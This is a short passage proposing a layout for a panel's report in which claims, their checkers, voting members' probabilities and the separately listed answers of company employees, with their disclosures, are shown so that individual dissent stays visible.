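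The first part of the report could list each important factual claim, who supplied it, who checked it and what access they had. The second could give the voting members' conclusion and their individual probabilities. The employees' answers would follow separately, next to their disclosures. If one of A's two researchers had said no, readers would see that she doubted her own company's claim while holding its shares, which a total of 6 to 4 would not show.
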